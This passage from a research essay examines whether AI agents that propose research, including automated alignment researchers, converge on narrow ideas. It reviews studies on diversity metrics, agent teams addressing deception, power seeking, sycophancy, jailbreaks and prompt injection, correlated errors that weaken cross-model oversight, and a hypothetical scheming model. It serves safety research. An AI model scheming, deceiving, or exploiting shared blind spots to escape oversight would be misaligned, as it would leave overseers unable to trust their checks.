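The clearest result is that groups of students produced more varied proposals than interdisciplinary experts, on both versions of the Vendi score. On neuroscience, the experts' titles kept recombining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use, while the students' ranged from hippocampal replay to alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. A model judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher overall (8.50 compared with 7.88 out of 10) but rated the students' as more workable.

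A leader probably narrows a group's proposals on a given topic, but this effect is harder to establish. Leader-led groups came second on the pooled score but near the bottom within topics. The paper's comparisons imply two different within-topic scores for the naive groups, 1.66 and 3.09, and the leader-led score falls between them. Further runs at two other temperatures support the higher figure, with naive groups scoring about 3.4 and leader-led groups 2.8.

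Seniority alone did not have this effect. When agents spoke as equals, senior personas scored 3.02 and junior ones 2.89, and prompts that gave firm directions made no significant difference compared with prompts that encouraged free exploration.

### Does discussion cause the narrowing?

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to *structural coupling*, in which agents who respond to one another synchronize their thinking and stop exploring separately. The transcripts of leader-led groups fit this account. Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions and pushed back in fewer than 1%. Their contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 between students' contributions and the first speaker's.

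The format of the discussion also mattered. With GPT-5.1 playing the same interdisciplinary experts, the within-topic score was 1.66 in the standard discussion and 2.82 in a format where every agent saw the full history. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that dense communication speeds up convergence. A third format, in which agents first wrote blind, without seeing one another's ideas, scored 2.53. With DeepSeek-V3, blind writing also led to less diverse proposals than full visibility among senior researchers (2.67 compared with 3.13), and about equally diverse ones among students. Blind writing made the opening contributions within a discussion more varied, but this advantage over full visibility did not last into the finished proposals.

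Larger groups produced only slightly more diverse proposals. Groups of seven scored 3.32 within topics, compared with 3.09 for groups of three. The study presents this as a sharp fall in diversity per agent, from 1.03 to 0.47, but every pool had 50 proposals regardless of group size, so the 7% increase in diversity is easier to interpret. Ueda and colleagues also found small gains from adding critics.

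A competing explanation is that one model cannot play several people convincingly. To test it, Chen and colleagues gave the three roles to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On five topics, mixing models raised the interdisciplinary score by 34% but did not raise the students' score, and they argue that a weakness in role-playing would have affected both. Their larger test on all 20 topics undercuts this argument, because mixing models raised the students' score from 2.76 to 3.40, with gains on 19 topics. The structure of the discussion clearly affects diversity, but so does using the same model for every role.

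### Giving each session different papers

Agents usually read some literature before proposing anything, so a developer could vary the reading instead of the discussion. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving models either no papers or eight papers at a time, chosen by one of five search strategies. For each topic and strategy, each model wrote 50 ideas, five from each of ten sets of papers.

Ideas generated from the same eight papers had a mean pairwise distance 5.6% to 17.9% lower than ideas generated without any literature. When the researchers pooled the ideas from all ten sets, the mean distance was 10.2% to 18.1% higher than without literature for four of the five strategies. Only 100 of the 1,225 pairs in each pool come from the same set, so the pooled score mostly reflects distances between ideas from different sets.

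Compared with using no literature, the overall pool of ideas widened for these four models, all from 2025. This comparison is needed because greater distance between sets than within them would show only that different papers separate the groups. The fifth strategy, which follows a chain of citations, left pooled diversity almost unchanged (−0.8%) and selected the most similar sets of papers.

Averaged over the strategies, literature raised diversity by 0.015 for the 2025 models but lowered it by 0.015 for their 2026 successors, mainly because the newer models' ideas were already more varied without any papers. For the newer models, different reading lists still separate the groups but no longer make the overall pool more diverse on average. The change between generations differed considerably across model families.

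To see why ideas from the same papers are alike, Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's probabilities for an existing idea changed. For 79% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on all four parts, from motivation to validation. Two ideas from the same set shared the most influential paper for a given part about 40% of the time, versus 12.5% if each paper were equally likely. Groups that drew on more varied sources also had more varied ideas, with a correlation of 0.70. The order of the papers affected which ones dominated, so a model given a longer reading list may not draw on all of it.

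### Scientists who use AI

Published science also shows a narrowing, though mostly from an earlier kind of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, of which a language model classified 310,957 as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, but the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range.

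That range is the *knowledge extent*. For a sample of 1,000 papers with embeddings $p_i$ and average embedding $c$, it is the distance from the average to the most remote paper:

$$KE=\max_i\lVert p_i-c\rVert$$

Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 such samples of AI papers and 1,000 of other papers in each field and compared the medians. The measure is a distance and does not count topics, although the abstract describes the result as a smaller volume of topics. The distance also depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, so the other 999 could be closer together without changing it much. A separate entropy measure was lower for AI papers too, so the finding does not depend on outliers alone.

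The association may not be causal, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence suggests that AI use is concentrated in areas with plentiful data. AI may have drawn scientists into those areas, or scientists already working there may have been the ones who could use it. Following the same scientists before and after they adopted AI would help separate these explanations. AI may not explain its users' higher output either, because productive scientists with large teams may adopt new tools sooner. However, the difference in output remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

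Papers that share any method may also look alike. Studies that use electron microscopes probably cover a narrower range than all other studies, but that wouldn't mean microscopes had narrowed science. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they could be narrow while science as a whole kept its range or even widened. Most of these scientists used AI to analyse data, not to decide what to study, so the result is weak evidence about agents that propose projects.

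## What does this mean for automated safety research?

Two studies by researchers at Anthropic give more direct evidence about agents that propose projects. Both measured the diversity of ideas from *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and revise experiments on making models safer. *Alignment* here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Different starting directions kept a team's ideas varied and seemed to speed up its work in one study, but made no lasting difference in the other. In both studies, the agents had a numerical score to improve, which many questions in safety research lack.

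### Nine agents and one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a single problem: train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The problem resembles the one people would face if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

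$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{full}}-a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{full}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which shared findings on a forum and code in a common store, reached 0.97 in five days.

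Each agent in that team had started from a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, one direction suggested using tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and another suggested reweighting the training data. A second team of nine had no directions and soon concentrated on a few kinds of idea, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, puts the second team's score at almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.69.

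To track diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families and computed the Shannon entropy across the agents at each point in time. Suppose that five agents are working on self-training, two on data filtering, one on ensembles and one on curricula. The entropy is

$$H=\tfrac59\log_2\tfrac95+\tfrac29\log_2\tfrac92+2\cdot\tfrac19\log_2 9\approx 1.66\text{ bits}$$

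which is an effective number of about 3.2 families. The ceiling is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, because nine agents can occupy at most nine families at once. Comparing the result with $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits, would make the team look more concentrated than it is. Even 3.17 is a demanding standard. Nine agents who each picked a family at random would average about 2.53 bits, since some of them would coincide by chance.

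The ceiling also falls as agents finish. It is 2.32 bits with five agents left, so part of any late decline may only reflect the smaller team. Wen and colleagues dropped the points with fewer than five agents, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The bigger weakness is that they ran only one team in each setting. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the agents within a team, but agents that read the same forum are not independent. One chance discovery could have drawn a whole team toward a good or poor method. The benefit of separate directions is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it compares only two teams.

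### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In a second, broader study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Before each team started, four other agents wrote it a survey of published methods. The agents on each team then proposed methods, trained a small model with each one for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on three to five safety tests.

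Across 1,601 methods, one kind of training accounted for most of the methods for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% used self-distillation, here meaning training the model on non-sycophantic answers it wrote itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the dominant literature on each failure.

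They also measured evenness within a moving window of 41 methods, using seven to ten families per failure. Averaged over the ten failures, evenness stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly. A value of 0.5 corresponds to roughly three equally common families, which seems hard to reconcile with the 98% figure. If 98% of a run's methods fell in one family, the run's evenness could not exceed 0.07.

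The two results use different labels. The percentages classify methods by their main kind of training, while the families come from the literature on each failure and can be based on other distinctions. In the main sycophancy run, for example, 74% of the methods also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction. The label "self-distillation" doesn't show whether a method used steering.

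Chen and colleagues conclude that the breadth of a team's ideas did not correlate with its performance, because diversity stayed roughly flat while scores rose. This is weak evidence, since they plotted the best score so far, which cannot fall regardless of diversity. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and in an appendix Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But evenness was hardly higher in that phase, and the first improvements are usually the easiest to find.

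A better test compares several teams on the same problem. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea, and seven with five different ideas, one per agent. The ideas came from experienced safety researchers. Teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for those that shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, an effective number of 1.3 families out of eight.

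The five ideas did not improve the final scores either. The teams without human ideas scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error. This is good evidence that handing out different proposals did not help on this task, but it doesn't show whether sustained diversity would have helped, because none of the teams sustained it.

Another experiment forced agents away from familiar methods for reducing sycophancy and power seeking. Agents could train a model only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated the proposed method above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it would be to a researcher who knew the literature. Chen and colleagues then compared the best methods with and without this filter, both on the safety tests and in audits where another model invents new scenarios.

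| Failure | Score on the safety tests | Behaviour in the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Better with the filter | Worse with the filter |
| Power seeking | About the same | Much better with the filter |

With so few runs, the mixed result could be due to chance. The filter also compared each method only with published work, so it did not stop agents from repeating one another.

### Why starting directions helped only once

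The experiments on starting directions differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning from a weaker model's labels | Resisting jailbreaks |
| Starting points | Nine vague directions | Five detailed human proposals |
| Background material | Code for baseline methods | Survey of published methods |
| Shared during the run | Findings and code | Findings, code and a ranking of methods |
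| Teams per setting | 1 | 7 |

Exploration may have helped more with learning from weak labels than with jailbreaks. Most published methods for learning from weak labels scored around 0.2, so agents that stayed close to them had little to gain. Strong jailbreak techniques were already in the literature, and agents could reach them from any starting point.

How specific the directions are may matter too. A vague direction leaves an agent free to find a version that works, while a detailed proposal either works or doesn't, and the instructions allowed agents to abandon it after a fair trial. Wen and colleagues similarly found during development that agents given specific ideas written in advance made much less progress than agents given vague directions.

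Sharing results probably speeds up convergence, because an agent can copy the leading method and improve it. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* attributed the narrowing of research proposals to similar contact. But both Anthropic teams had a forum, so the forum alone cannot explain why only one of them converged. Removing the forum might also lower performance. In a test on sycophancy, the best method closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it. Agents without internet access reached 29.4% with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues warn that repeated runs vary by more than these differences. They did not report diversity for these tests, so the tests don't show whether the forum or the survey narrows a team's ideas.

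Finally, the numerical score gives agents a good reason to converge. Once one agent finds a method that works, improving it is often a better use of the next hour than trying something unrelated.

### What the method families leave out

A method family records how an agent trains the model but not why the agent thinks the model fails, which is part of the framing. The table shows four possible proposals for a model that abandons correct answers when a user objects.

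| Technique | Assumed cause: pressure hides what the model knows | Assumed cause: the model was never sure |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on its own answers | Train it to give the answer it gives without pressure | Train it on answers it reached after checking the facts |
| Preference optimization | Favour answers that hold firm | Favour answers that admit doubt |

Labeling ideas by technique would distinguish the rows but not the columns. A team of agents could therefore use both techniques equally often and get the maximum entropy score, even if every agent assumed that the model knew the answer.

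Something like this may have happened in the April study. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The families below are an interpretation of those descriptions.

| Method | Plausible family | Weak labels it relies on most | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Evolutionary | Those that match a signal inside the strong model | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Self-training | Those that a model of the teacher's errors rates as likely to be right | 0.78 |
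| Overlap density | Data filtering | Those that fit how the strong model groups the examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Curriculum | Those the teacher is confident about, used first | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Confidence weighting | Those on examples the strong model learns most from | 0.62 |

Five methods in five families have an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum for five. But all five include a step that sets how much to trust each weak label, and if they are grouped by that shared assumption instead of by family, their entropy is zero. An alternative framing is that the strong model already knows the answers and needs a way to express them, so the weak labels hardly matter. The first two methods draw partly on this idea, so the five don't have identical framings. The task also encouraged the shared assumption by supplying weak labels, and Wen and colleagues chose these five methods because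 they were interesting. The example shows that entropy can differ greatly between coding by technique and coding by framing, but not how much it usually differs.

Assigning each method to only one family can also make a team's ideas look more diverse than they are. The top method in the table inspects the strong model's internal states, weights examples by confidence, uses an evolutionary search and combines 16 trained models, so it would fit at least four of the eleven families. If every agent on a team combined these same four techniques, the coder could still label each agent's method by a different technique.

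The coder was also a Claude model in both studies. In August, Claude Opus 4.8 built the families from a literature review and labelled proposals that other copies of Opus 4.8 had written. This raises the same concern as when GPT-4o labelled its own fitness products. Neither study reports a comparison with human labels.

Published human ideas from the August study suggest that people and agents may share framings. For deception, the best human proposal and the best AAR proposal both involved training the model on its own honest answers. Both relied on the assumption that the model knows the truth and that pressure changes what it reports. The people and agents could have reached that assumption separately or taken it from the same papers. One of the four agents that wrote each survey covered the causes of the failure, so every AAR on a team could read the same explanation before proposing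 anything.

### When no score can correct an assumption

An agent with a wrong theory of sycophancy will usually find out, because its methods will score badly. In the August study, teams working on two failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, switched from fine-tuning to preference optimization about halfway through, once it performed better. Much safety research lacks scores that would expose a wrong theory in this way.

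Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides the field by how people can evaluate the work. *Empirical* alignment research produces predictions that experiments can test, such as whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere. The easiest cases have a number to improve, and Carlsmith's examples include reducing sycophancy and improving training with weak supervision, the kinds of problem the AARs worked on. People have to judge *conceptual* alignment research without an experiment or proof that settles the matter. Examples include identifying new ways an AI system could become dangerous, defining what an agent is, and combining many results into an overall case that a model is safe.

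Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating empirical safety research than conceptual research. People have a good record of evaluating experimental science and a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist. Carlsmith also expects automated empirical work to help with conceptual research, for example by testing ways for people to check research they could not evaluate alone.

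Shared framings matter more in conceptual work because repeated agreement can look like accumulating evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

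Papers that share an assumption can provide much weaker evidence of safety than papers that make separate ones. Suppose reviewers start with a 20% probability that the model is scheming, and all ten papers report reassuring results. A safe model always produces such a result. A scheming model has a 50% chance of producing one if the paper's main assumption is right, and always produces one if it is wrong. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the papers make ten separate assumptions, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.06%. If they share one assumption, it falls only to 2.5%, and another thousand papers with the same assumption would barely lower it further.

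Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal the problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. They also say that people make systematic mistakes when judging whether a body of research is broad enough.

Numerical scores protect against wrong assumptions only when the tests expose those assumptions. Chen and colleagues had one team improve its score on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, the trained model closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

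### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Several studies suggest that models from different companies make correlated errors, so a mixed team of them may offer less protection than it would if their errors were independent. However, these studies examined answers and judgements rather than research proposals.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people probably choose the same ones.

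The tendency of more capable models to make more similar mistakes is harder to dismiss. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The trend remained after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for shared developers. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, and the models are now at least a generation old.

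Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models provided about 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. But Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. This hides any mistake most people share, so human errors may look more independent than they are.

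*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The human range comes from earlier research, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the questions. Questions with unexpected outcomes make most forecasters, human or model, wrong in the same direction.

Choosing a checker from another model family may help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate is

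$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

By this formula, a small loss of accuracy can cancel most of the benefit. If both models accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family accepts 25%, that share rises to 9.5%.

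This evidence weakens the hope that a second model will notice a hidden assumption in the first model's proposal, since the same gap in knowledge could affect both the proposal and its review. It doesn't show that models propose research with the same hidden assumptions.

### Could convergence reflect the best method?

If one method works better than the rest, competent researchers should end up using it. A team that kept trying weaker approaches to maintain the entropy of its ideas would waste time.

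The sycophancy results support this explanation. When Chen and colleagues limited agents to plain fine-tuning on any data they could build, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. Allowing a form of self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and agents used it in 84% of the methods that passed the checks on general ability. Without restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%. These are single runs, but the differences are large and give the agents a good reason to favour self-distillation.

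In the power-seeking results, by contrast, the novelty filter led to a method that scored about as well on the safety tests as the one from the ordinary search and was much safer in the audits. The ordinary search had therefore settled before finding the safest method available. The method found with the filter may still have used preference optimization, because the filter rated how surprising a method was and did not exclude any family of methods.

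Timing can help separate the two explanations. Agents that converge after running experiments may have learned what works, but convergence before any experiment must come from the model's priors. Wen and colleagues saw this early convergence when they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool was heavily skewed toward directions such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not eliminate it.

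Early agreement can reflect sound judgement, as when engineers all reject a perpetual-motion machine. But on a conceptual question, agents never get results that could show whether their first guess was right. People have the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether until experiments and a new theory overturned the idea. Narrow framings among AI agents would be a new problem only if people's proposals covered a wider range.

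### A study that could decide

Neither Anthropic study compared the diversity of the agents' ideas with that of human ideas. As a first step, coders could label the AAR methods from the August study and the 30 human proposals by assumed cause, then compare the two groups. This would need no new experiments, because every AAR method already has a short paper, written before any results, with a section on its motivation, and the human proposals follow a similar format.

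Only seven of the human proposals concern jailbreaks, which is too few for a firm answer. If one researcher in ten assumes a particular cause, there is a 48% chance that it will appear in none of seven proposals. With 40 proposals, that chance falls below 2%. At the August rate of $150 an hour for up to eight hours per proposal, 40 proposals would cost at most $48,000 per question.

A fuller study could use two questions, one with a numerical score and one that researchers could settle only by argument when they first asked it. The second could be a problem that was resolved after the models' training data ended, a kind of test case that Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Graders would then have an answer that the agents had not seen. The human participants would also have to be unfamiliar with the later work and write without a model's help. The August study let researchers use AI assistants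 to search for papers and write up their ideas, which could have made the human proposals more like the agents'.

For each question, the study would collect one proposal from each member of these groups:

- 40 researchers working alone.
- 40 fresh sessions of one model, without a forum or a shared survey.
- 40 sessions of the same model that all read one survey.
- 40 sessions divided among models from several companies.
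- 40 sessions of the first model, each told to begin from a different possible cause.

An editor would put the motivation sections into a uniform style, so that coders could not easily tell whether a person or a model wrote them. Two human coders would then label each proposal's assumed cause and, separately, its technique. Their list of causes should include some that outside experts consider possible but that appear in no proposal. The main results would be the effective number of causes in each group, the share of proposals based on the most common cause, and whether the cause that later evidence supported appears in any proposal.

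A second stage would test what happens once results arrive. Several teams would work on the scored question with a forum and several without. The researchers would compare whole teams, since agents within a team influence one another. They would record the assumed causes before the first experiment and again at the end.

If the models' first proposals covered as many causes as people's and narrowed only after experiments, the convergence in the Anthropic studies would look like learning. If the models' proposals were narrower from the start and left out the correct cause, but some researchers named it, that would directly support the concern about conceptual research. People and models might also miss the same cause, in which case adding human proposals to an agent team would not fix the problem.
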